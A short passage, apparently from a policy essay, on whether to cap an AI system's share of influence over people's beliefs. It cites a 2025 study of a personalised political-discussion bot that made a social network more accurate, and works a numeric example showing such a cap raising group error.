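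A system can also fail the cap while making people better informed. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which a personalised bot discussed political statements with members of a social network. Participants often followed the bot, sought out others who agreed with it, and moved towards the truth. Because the bot changed the network as well as people's beliefs, a map of the network drawn beforehand would have understated its influence.

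If a bot like this had a 40% share of influence and was 1 point too high, while everyone else started 3 points too high on average, a 10% cap would raise the group's error from 2.2 points to 2.8 (derived here). A regulator could exempt systems that have been more accurate than the public on questions with known answers. But on questions where nobody can check the answer, people would then have the least protection from the systems they trust most.
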